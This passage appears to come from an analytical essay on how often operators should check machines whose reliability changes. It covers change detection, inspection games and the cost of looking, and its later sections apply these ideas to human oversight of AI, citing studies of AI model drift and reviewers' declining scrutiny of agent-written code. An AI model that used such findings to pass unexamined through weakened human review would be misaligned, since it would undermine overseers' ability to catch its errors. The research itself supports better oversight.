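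Reliability can depend on conditions. The pump might fail 25 times per 1,000 hours in freezing weather and once per 1,000 hours otherwise. If the weather is freezing a fifth of the time, the best single interval is 4.2 hours, which costs 0.48 units an hour. Checking every 2 hours in freezing weather and every 10 hours otherwise lowers the cost to 0.36. The operator can choose the interval by reading a thermometer, so she doesn't have to detect the change in failure rate.

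**Clustered failures.** Suppose grit contaminates the coolant 5 percent of the time, for weeks at a stretch, and affects the pump the same way frost does. On a schedule based on the average failure rate, the operator would check every 6.7 hours. But 57 percent of all failures happen in the gritty periods, so after finding a failure she should check about every 2.6 hours. If several pumps share the coolant, she should also check the others sooner. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) points out that people who share an AI model face a similar risk, since it may give them all the same wrong advice.

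### Detecting a change

An operator who can't see the cause of a change has to infer the change from her checks. Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to factory quality control. Shewhart's control charts raised an alarm when the latest measurement fell outside set limits. A small change may never produce such a measurement, so Page proposed the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which adds up the evidence from successive measurements.

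After each check, the operator divides the probability of the result at the new failure rate by its probability at the old rate. She adds the natural logarithm of that ratio to a running score, which she never lets fall below zero, and raises the alarm when the score reaches a threshold. With checks every 10 hours, the chance of finding a failure is 1.0 percent at the old rate and 22.1 percent at the new one, so a failure adds 3.10 to the score and a clean check subtracts 0.24.

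| Threshold | What raises the alarm | Average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One failure | 1,005 hours | 45 hours |
| 4 | Usually two failures at most 10 checks apart | About 11,500 hours | 94 hours |

Her choice of threshold depends on how often the rate changes. She loses 1.6 units for each hour she checks too rarely after a real change, and 0.32 for each hour she checks too often after a false alarm. If a false alarm makes her check too often for 100 hours, she loses less with the lower threshold when the rate rises more often than about once in 2,700 hours.

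Moustakides proved that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes independent observations and known statistics before and after the change. Operators rarely know the new rate in advance. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe variants that estimate it from the data, though these usually need to store more past observations.

The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev assumed that the observer also knows the chance, ρ, that the change happens in any one period. Let p be the probability that it has already happened. Before each check, p rises to

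p + (1 − p)ρ,

and the operator then updates it with Bayes' rule. She raises the alarm when p passes a threshold. If the pump's rate changes on average once in 10,000 hours, finding one failure after a long clean run raises p only to 9 percent. A second failure at the next check raises it to 70 percent. If changes come once in 1,000 hours, a single failure is enough to raise p to 52 percent.

Being more certain that a change is real takes surprisingly little extra time. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a noisy signal whose average shifts by one standard deviation, with a 1 percent chance of the shift at each step. When they accepted a 12 percent chance of a false alarm, Shiryaev's rule detected the shift with an average delay of 6.9 observations. Reducing that chance to 0.00056 percent, about 20,000 times lower, only quadrupled the delay, to 27.6 observations.

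### Paying for each observation

Shiryaev's model puts no penalty on observations, so the observer looks at every step. *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2011) adds a limit on the average number of observations before the change. In its solution, the observer skips observations while p is below a lower threshold and raises the alarm when p passes an upper one.

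Suppose an engineer can test a machine at most once a day, the chance of a change is 1 percent a day, and the lower threshold is 5 percent. Because p grows with time even when she learns nothing, a test that leaves p near zero lets her wait six days before p passes the threshold and she tests again. If the test leaves p at 2 percent, she waits four days. If it leaves p above 5 percent, she tests again the next day. The wait depends on the last reading, as in Elkind's rule.

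In simulations with moderate false-alarm probabilities, this method more than halved the number of observations and lengthened the delay by at most 10 percent. Skipping observations according to a plan fixed in advance did much worse. The method needs a value for ρ so that the engineer can calculate how fast p grows while she waits. Veeravalli and Banerjee also describe a version of CUSUM that works without ρ by making the wait longer when the evidence against a change is stronger.

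### Why rare checks find changes late

An operator who checks rarely may also be slow to learn that she should check more often, especially if faults disappear before she looks. The table gives the average time until she first finds a failure if λ rises to 25 per 1,000 hours just after a check.

| Interval between checks | If the pump stays broken | If each fault is visible for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
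| 30 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 2 hours | 41 hours | 161 hours |
| 10 hours | 45 hours | 805 hours |
| 100 hours | 109 hours | 8,050 hours |

When the pump stays broken, even the 10-hour schedule adds only about five hours to the delay, because the operator mostly has to wait for a failure to happen. For brief faults, the delay grows in proportion to the interval. An operator who had learned to check every 100 hours would see her first fault after eleven months on average. Operators therefore take longest to discover a decline in the machines that have been most reliable, because they check those least often. A minimum rate of checking would limit this delay, though the extra checks look wasteful until reliability changes.

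### Discounting old evidence

A long clean record can mislead the operator even after she has found failures. Suppose the pump ran for 9,000 hours without a failure, and she has found five in the 200 hours since the change. Her whole record gives a rate of 5 failures in 9,200 hours and an interval of 13.6 hours between checks. If she counts only the last 1,000 hours, the interval is 4.5 hours. If she counts only the last 200, she gets the correct interval of 2 hours.

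But short memories are unreliable when the failure rate hasn't changed. At the old rate, a 200-hour window contains no failures 82 percent of the time, and an operator who relied only on such a window would conclude that she never needed to check.

Bandit theorists face the same trade-off when the payoffs of slot machines change. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) analyses two ways to give old observations less weight. A discounted average multiplies the weight of every past observation by a constant at each step, so with a constant of 0.99 an observation 100 steps old has 37 percent of the weight of a new one. A sliding window gives recent observations full weight and ignores the rest. Both methods are close to the best possible when payoffs change abruptly. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes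 experiments in which the sliding window did slightly better.

The best algorithms for machines with unchanging payoffs have a regret that grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays, because they almost stop playing the machines that seem worse. The 2008 paper also proves that if payoffs can change abruptly, any algorithm with this property can have a regret nearly proportional to the number of plays. It plays the seemingly worse machines too rarely to detect that one of them has become the best.

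### When the inspected party can anticipate the check

Unlike a pump, a contractor might know when he will be checked. Suppose a contractor must test the pumps every day. Skipping a day's tests saves him 50 units, but he pays a penalty of 500 if an inspector comes that day. If she comes every tenth day, he can do the tests on those days and skip the other nine without penalty.

Game theorists have studied such conflicts since Dresher proposed the inspection game in the 1960s. In the simplest version, neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always comes, the contractor always works, so she should stay at home, and then he should skip the tests. In equilibrium both choose at random, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent. Let y be the probability of an inspection. Skipping gains the contractor

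50 − 500y,

which is zero when y is 10 percent. If an inspection costs 10 units and catching a skipped test is worth 200, the inspector is indifferent when he skips 5 percent of the time.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) notes that each side's probability depends only on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the penalty would therefore halve the inspections and leave the skipping at 5 percent. The inspector does better if she can commit in advance. If she announces that she will inspect on a random 11 percent of days, and the contractor believes her, the contractor never gains by skipping.

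*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) examines an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the inspected party can count. If she can commit to her random strategy, he obeys the rules as long as she has visits left. A schedule also shouldn't make it safe to break the rules in the days after a visit. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) therefore schedules inspections with gaps that roughly follow an exponential distribution, so that the chance of a visit doesn't depend on past visits.

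*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) reports a field test with vendors who were selling hake illegally. Where inspectors came often and on a predictable schedule, vendors hid the fish about 3.5 times as often as under any other combination of frequency and predictability.

However, random checks raised the loss for the coolant pump from 0.2 to 0.3 units an hour. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) finds that regular reviews are best when an inspector mainly wants information, but that she should inspect at random, with a constant chance at every moment, when she mainly wants to motivate the inspected party.

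Predictable inspections can also motivate people in some settings. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a firm that can report its own lapses and whose compliance, once achieved, persists for some time. In this model, compliance is highest when inspections follow a regular cycle that pauses after each self-reported lapse.

### How people respond when advice gets worse

Liu reanalysed a chess experiment by Chong and colleagues, in which people chose a move, saw an AI's advice and then made a final choice. For one group, the advice was right 80 percent of the time for the first 20 trials and 20 percent for the last 10. In the ten trials before the change, 70 percent of this group's final moves were good. The figure fell to 21 percent in the next five trials and rose to 33 percent in the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice showed no comparable drop,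 so the players had not become worse at chess.

A CUSUM chart would have detected this change quickly. A player using one could add a point for each wrong piece of advice, subtract one for each right piece without going below zero, and raise the alarm at three points. The alarm would come 4.5 trials after the change on average, with a false alarm about every 135 trials. Most such players would have stopped trusting the advice by the last five trials. But this assumes that they learned after every move whether the advice had been right, and knew that its accuracy might collapse.

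In the 1993 flight simulation, by contrast, people caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied, but it had alternated from the start. A single change after a long stable period is harder to notice. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which users often kept their trust in an AI system after an update made it worse. In another study it cites, telling users about an update helped repair their trust after failures.

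### AI systems that change between versions

Deployed language models change in most of the ways described above. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Most updates left behaviour stable or improved it, but performance fell in 22.9 percent of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt did not state. After one minor update, GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to produce skimmable text when the prompt did not ask for it.

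The changes also depend on the task. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) gave programming tasks to several versions of Anthropic's Claude. Code for database queries and logins stayed stable, while code for tasks with structured data varied much more between versions. With Claude Sonnet 4, one database function passed every test one day and failed one test the next, possibly because the provider had changed something without notice.

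One failure is weak evidence that a language model's reliability has changed, because the model can answer the same question differently each time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT models in which repeated runs of the same version disagreed in 2.8 percent of cases on one measurement and 7.0 percent on another. It also describes stronger evidence of unannounced change from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Users therefore can't assume that a model's reliability has stayed the same just because its name has.

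Do people adjust their checking to such changes? Yu, Jia and colleagues (*Habituation at the Gate*, 2026) followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents over seven months. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent and comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human code in the same projects fell over the period. Yu and colleagues thought the reviewers had most likely become habituated and were inspecting less.

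However, they did not measure the code's quality over time, and it may have improved because all the agents received updates. Under the square-root rule, a 22 percent cut in checking would be optimal if the error rate had fallen by 39 percent. Comments are also a poor measure of checking, because a careful reviewer makes fewer of them on better code. The best evidence for habituation is that approvals rose with each reviewer's experience but hardly at all with the calendar date. Better agents should have raised approvals for all reviewers at the same time.

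*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, found a similarly gradual shift among users of its coding agent, Claude Code. Experienced users let the agent act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. They may have moved from approving every step to watching for problems, or simply changed a default setting that requires approval. The longest runs nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45, and Anthropic reported that this growth was smooth across model releases. If users had been adjusting to each version's reliability, run length should have jumped with each new version.

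In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said that how closely they oversaw AI depended on the stakes, the time available, their confidence in the AI and their interest in the task. The first three correspond roughly to k, c and λ, but no normative model includes interest. Some also described checking less without noticing it at the time.

### An adaptive benchmark

A fair benchmark for such users has to estimate the failure rate from what they have seen and track the chance that the rate has changed. It would therefore require more checks after an announced update or a switch to an unfamiliar task.

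For AI systems, tests at each update could provide some of the evidence that reliability has changed. *RADE* (2026) proposes running every new version on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set. Testers then count how often the new version chooses a different type of outcome from the old one, such as answering a request instead of refusing it. They need to compare this figure with how often a single version's type of outcome changes when the same request is repeated. The count misses changes in the content of an answer, so testers have to score correctness separately.

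The benchmark requires more assumptions when reliability changes than when it is fixed. The analyst has to specify how often reliability changes, by how much, whether it changes gradually or all at once, and which causes of change the operator can see. If the party being checked can anticipate checks, the analyst also has to specify that party's payoffs.

Whether an operator counts as complacent can depend on these assumptions. When the operator finds one failure after a long clean run, the expected failure rate implies a check every 5.5 hours if the rate changes once in 10,000 hours, and every 2.7 hours if it changes once in 1,000 hours. An operator who checks every 5.5 hours is therefore eutactic under the first assumption but complacent under the second, and her own record may be too short to show which is true. An experimenter can remove this uncertainty by telling participants how often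 the rate will change, but in a working plant someone has to estimate it from the histories of many similar machines.

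## What a check costs and what it reveals

To work out how often an operator should have checked a pump, an investigator needs to know both how the pump's reliability changes and c, the cost of a check. The examples so far have mostly set c at 1 unit for the coolant pump. In a real plant, somebody has to estimate c, which has several parts.

### The parts of c

Most obviously, checking an instrument takes time. Gray and Fu (2004), in *Soft constraints in interactive behavior*, estimated how long people need to get a single word or number from a computer screen or from memory.

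| Source of the information | Estimated time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| A known place on the screen, by moving the eyes | 0.5 |
| A covered window, by moving the mouse and clicking | 1.0–1.5 |
| A weak memory | 0.5–1.0 |
| A well-learned memory | 0.1–0.3 |

Most of these figures are approximate because they come from computer models of the eyes, hands and memory. They suggest that hiding a reading behind another window at least doubles the time needed to check it, and that the operator can then recall a half-remembered value faster than they can look it up.

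Checking instruments also places demands on memory, because the operator has to retain one reading while she takes the next. In an experiment in *Information Foraging for Perceptual Decisions*, people viewed two moving patterns in turn and then reported the direction of one of them. The fitted time constants for losing information about the first pattern ranged from 3 to 18 seconds. People lost little during the experiment's one-second delays. But if the loss continued exponentially, an operator who returned to a dial after ten seconds would retain between 4 and 57 percent of what she had taken in.

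A check can also interrupt another task. *Improving Memory after Interruption* (Morgan, Patrick and colleagues, 2009) reviews experiments in which interrupted people forgot planned actions, made more errors and took longer to resume. In one study, an eight-second warning before the switch helped people resume sooner, but it saved less time than it took. Some of c therefore arises after the check is over, and researchers can measure it only by comparing interrupted with uninterrupted work.

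Money and imposed delays are the easiest parts of a check's cost to measure. An experimenter can also set them, as Sheridan and Rouse did with their penalty for each sample.

### The value of the next-best look

For a busy operator, the largest part of c is often the opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other use of her time. In the restless bandit example, an operator with twenty machines made two checks an hour, and each was worth 4.5 units. If a leaking valve takes up half her time, she can make only one check an hour. The best interval for every machine doubles, and the value of a check rises fourfold, to 18 units. On a quiet night, when she has time for four checks an hour, the value of a check drops to 1.1 units.

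The benchmark interval for a single machine therefore changes with the workload. If a check of the coolant pump costs 1 unit on a quiet shift and 4 on a busy one, the best interval is 10 hours on the quiet shift and 20 on the busy one. An investigator who read only the log would find that the operator checked half as often when the plant was in difficulty, although she may have been eutactic (checking at the best interval) on both shifts.

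Being busy doesn't always justify fewer checks. If the strain that keeps the operator busy also makes the pump fail four times as often, the two effects cancel and she should still check every 10 hours. To judge whether she checked often enough, the investigator needs a record of her other work and the pump's condition.

### When a look takes a second longer

Gray and Fu tested whether such small differences in effort affect how often people look. They asked 72 undergraduates to program a simulated video recorder to record four television shows. A window just below the recorder held the start time, end time, day and channel of each show. One group could see these details throughout. A second group had to click on grey boxes to see them. A third group memorised the details and passed a test before each attempt. Everyone kept programming each show until they got it right twice in a row.

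All the students could look up the details at any time, so they could have avoided every mistake by checking. Yet the group that had memorised the details needed significantly fewer attempts than either of the others. Even in successful attempts, 75 percent of the students with grey boxes left a setting at least once before it was correct and had to return to it, compared with 50 percent of those who could see the details and 42 percent of those who had memorised them.

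The students with grey boxes opened 1.31 boxes on average per successful attempt, and they rarely opened one to verify a setting they had just made. Gray and Fu tracked the eyes of eight more students to find out how often people look when they only have to move their eyes. These students looked at the details 4.3 times as often. The comparison is rough, because it uses eye fixations from one experiment and mouse clicks from another, and people may glance at a visible window without needing anything from it.

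In *The Soft Constraints Hypothesis* (2006), Gray, Sims and colleagues varied the cost of checking within a single experiment. Students copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks that they could see only when they uncovered it. Each condition had at least 16 students.

| How students uncovered the pattern | Times uncovered | Length of first look (seconds) | Blocks placed correctly after first look |
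|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a key | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Moving the cursor onto it | 6.4 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Moving the cursor onto it and waiting one second | 4.1 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The one-second wait reduced the number of looks by more than a third and made the first look almost twice as long. Students memorised more at each look so that they would need fewer. In a second experiment, they had to click a button to see the pattern. Shrinking the button from 260 pixels across to 8 made it slower to hit and reduced the number of looks from 5.1 to 3.5. A third experiment used six delays between zero and 3.2 seconds, and the number of looks fell as the delay grew.

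Researchers disagree about whether people are trying to save memory or time. Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz, who devised the block-copying task, thought that people avoid using memory even when this takes longer. Their participants usually looked at the pattern twice for each block, once for its colour and once for its position. Placing a block this way took 3 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after a single look. Gray and colleagues replied that people used single looks only near the end of a pattern, when they had already seen it several times, so the 1.5 seconds left out the time they had spent learning it earlier. In their account, people choose whichever mixture of looking and remembering takes the least time.

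Later experiments have confirmed that people look less often when they have to wait for each look. *Differential aspects of attention predict the depth of visual working memory encoding* describes two experiments in which a total of 24 people copied patterns of six shapes, with a delay of 0.2, 1.5 or 3 seconds before each look. Longer delays made people look less often and memorise more. In *Just-in-Time Encoding Into Visual Working Memory Is Contingent Upon Constant Availability*, people whose pattern was always visible memorised just under one item per look.

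Morgan and colleagues tried to use the effect. Their 48 students remembered more of a ten-block pattern when they had to uncover it with the mouse, and even more when they also had to wait one second. In two further experiments, a longer delay helped people resume the task after interruptions, though they took longer to finish it.

This would be a dangerous way to design a control room. An accurate memory of a block pattern is as good as another look because the pattern stays the same, but a needle moves, so a memory of its position goes out of date. Operators therefore have more reason than these students to look again, and the effect may differ in size for them. But the students with the video recorder relied on memory even though their mistakes kept them in the experiment longer. Gray and Fu expected the temptation to rely on memory to be greater for a process operator who has to cross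 the room to read a display.

### Every checking rate is optimal for some cost

Suppose researchers calculate that an operator should check the coolant pump every 10 hours but find that she checks it every 20. With a λ of 0.001 and a k of 20, her interval is optimal if c is 4 instead of 1. If she checked every 5 hours, her interval would be optimal for a c of 0.25. In general, an interval of T is optimal when c equals the pump's Whittle index at that interval, kλT²/2, so an analyst who can choose c freely will find that every operator is eutactic. Economists and statisticians call this an identification problem, because several sets of causes could produce the same behaviour. Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) list many theories of perception, movement and thought that start by assuming optimal adaptation, and researchers who use any of them have to guard against this kind of circularity.

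*Eye Movements as Proxy for Visual Working Memory Usage* compared healthy people with patients who had Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder. When everyone had to wait before each look, the patients still looked often. The researchers suggested that memorising even one or two shapes took the patients so much effort that looking again was still easier. This is plausible, but we can't tell from frequent looking alone whether the patients found remembering hard or just didn't mind waiting.

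One remedy is to measure c before observing how often people check. Gray and colleagues took the times for eye movements, mouse movements and memory retrieval from earlier research. They then had a computer program learn the fastest sequence of actions at each delay, and reported that this sequence closely matched what the students did. For the pump, researchers could time the walk and the test, then estimate the value of the work the operator would otherwise do in those minutes.

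Another remedy is to change one cost by a known amount and predict how the interval will change. The table gives three reasons why an operator with a c of 1 might check every 20 hours. The researchers first charge her an extra unit for each check, then add 20 units to the loss for each hidden hour in a separate trial.

| Why she checks every 20 hours | Interval if a check costs 1 unit more (hours) | Interval if a hidden hour costs 20 units more (hours) |
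|---|---|---|
| A check really costs her 4 units | 22.4 | 14.1 |
| She thinks the pump fails a quarter as often as it does | 28.3 | 14.1 |
| She treats a hidden hour as costing 5 units, not 20 | 28.3 | 8.9 |

Adding one unit to the cost of a check raises it by a quarter for someone whose checks cost 4, but doubles it for someone whose checks cost 1. Together, the two trials distinguish all three explanations. Only the first operator is eutactic, because the second assumes the wrong failure rate and the third has the wrong priorities.

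The test assumes that people accept the added charges as stated and adjust their intervals correctly. But they have little incentive to be exact. An operator whose best interval has risen from 20 hours to 28 loses only 6 percent if she stays at 20, so researchers would need many observations to distinguish the explanations. The block-copying experiments had an advantage because each student looked several times in every trial.

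### Looking without detecting

The inspection formulas include a chance that a check will miss a failure, but that chance is fixed. For human observers, it depends on how often there is a failure to find.

Psychologists have studied this in visual search, in which people look for a target, such as a knife in an X-ray of a bag, and report whether it is there. Prevalence is the share of images that contain a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2005 report by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that people doing an artificial baggage-screening task missed about four times as large a share of targets at 1 percent prevalence as at 50 percent. This rise in the miss rate when targets are rare is called the low-prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40 percent or more of targets when prevalence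 is 10 percent or lower.

The same article cites miss rates as high as 30 percent for radiologists and 95 percent for baggage screeners. These rates don't show how much rarity contributes, because a faint tumour or a well-hidden weapon is hard to see however common it is. But the targets are certainly rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. It also points out that older research on vigilance used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a medical image stays in view until the radiologist moves on, so she can miss a tumour even with the image in front of her.

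An operator who follows the square-root rule also faces a low prevalence of failures, since only about 1 percent of her checks find the coolant pump broken. If she missed 30 percent of the failures present when she checked, then by the formula for imperfect checks, the best interval for the coolant pump would fall from 10 hours to 7.3 and the total cost would rise by more than a third. She is unlikely to misread a test tap that gives no water, but she could easily overlook a small crack or one wrong number in a column.

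The right remedy depends on why people miss rare targets. They may stop searching too soon, answer "no" out of habit, or need more evidence before they recognise something they don't expect. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* favours the last explanation for displays that change over time, which resemble instrument panels more than still images do. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) measured how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched at prevalences of 10 and 50 percent, and attributed most of the misses to this drift. Making people search for longer would help if they stop too soon, but would help less if they aren't paying attention.

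Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people detect rare targets, including slowing them down and having them search in pairs. Only one worked, which was to give people short bursts of searching in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports some success with probe trials, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports some with rewards. A plant could introduce harmless faults for operators to find, but each one would add to the time spent checking.

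Drivers, too, notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare. This complicates Moray's proposal to judge complacency by how often people check, because an operator who looks at the optimal rate but notices nothing would count as eutactic. Even with an eye tracker, the 1993 flight simulation would not have shown whether participants noticed that a pointer was off-centre.

### Reading what an AI has written

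A look at a dial takes about half a second, but checking a page of AI-written code or text may take many minutes. The experiments with one-second delays are weak evidence about checks this long, because Gray and colleagues limited their theory to actions lasting from a third of a second to three seconds and acknowledged that deliberate strategies can override it.

A reviewer chooses how long to read as well as how often. Suppose an AI's output contains a serious error with probability e, an error that gets through costs M, and a reader finds an existing error within m minutes with probability 1 − e^(−m/10), where the e with an exponent is the usual mathematical constant. If each minute of reading costs w, the reviewer gains most by reading for

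m = 10 × ln(eM/(10w))

minutes, or not at all if this is negative. With M at 500 units:

| Chance of an error | Cost of a minute | Best reading time (minutes) | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 16 | 80% |
| 5% | 1 | 9 | 60% |
| 10% | 2 | 9 | 60% |
| 2% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

As errors become rarer, a reviewer who makes the best use of her time finds a smaller share of them, so some of the low-prevalence effect could be rational. Doubling the value of her other work lowers that share as much as halving the error rate does.

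*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents such a rise in workload at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to the company's code) from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

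| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These shares and the growth in volume imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but gave about twice as many approvals without comment as before.

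This is consistent with reviewers' time having become more valuable, but there are other possible explanations. The company deliberately had some work skip human review, and if the automated reviews caught many errors, fewer remained for people to find. Reviewers may also have become complacent. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that engineers later reversed, which makes a sudden drop in quality less likely but does not rule out defects that take longer to appear. As in the study by Yu and colleagues, the number of comments is an imperfect measure of how carefully people read.

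Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. That time includes waiting, so it doesn't show that reviewers spent longer reading, but they did write about 9 percent more comments on the labelled pull requests. To estimate c, a company would need to record the minutes reviewers spend.

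AI also makes a quick check less informative. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that reviewers of academic papers used to treat clear prose as a sign of careful work, but that this no longer works because anyone can now generate competent prose. If bad papers are as well written as good ones, a reviewer who skims for style spends as much time as before and learns nothing about quality. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes an AI-generated review that seemed competent at first. Another version omitted eleven of the papers the researchers had assigned, which a reader could detect only by comparing the review with the list of papers.

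Checking an AI agent takes more effort when its task has more steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found some form of human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggested that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and that experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may also give them harder tasks.

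People with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people with 750 sessions. Users also interrupted more often as they gained experience, with the share of interrupted turns rising from 5 to 9 percent. An interruption shows that the user was paying attention at that moment. An approval is weaker evidence of attention, because a user can approve an action without reading it.
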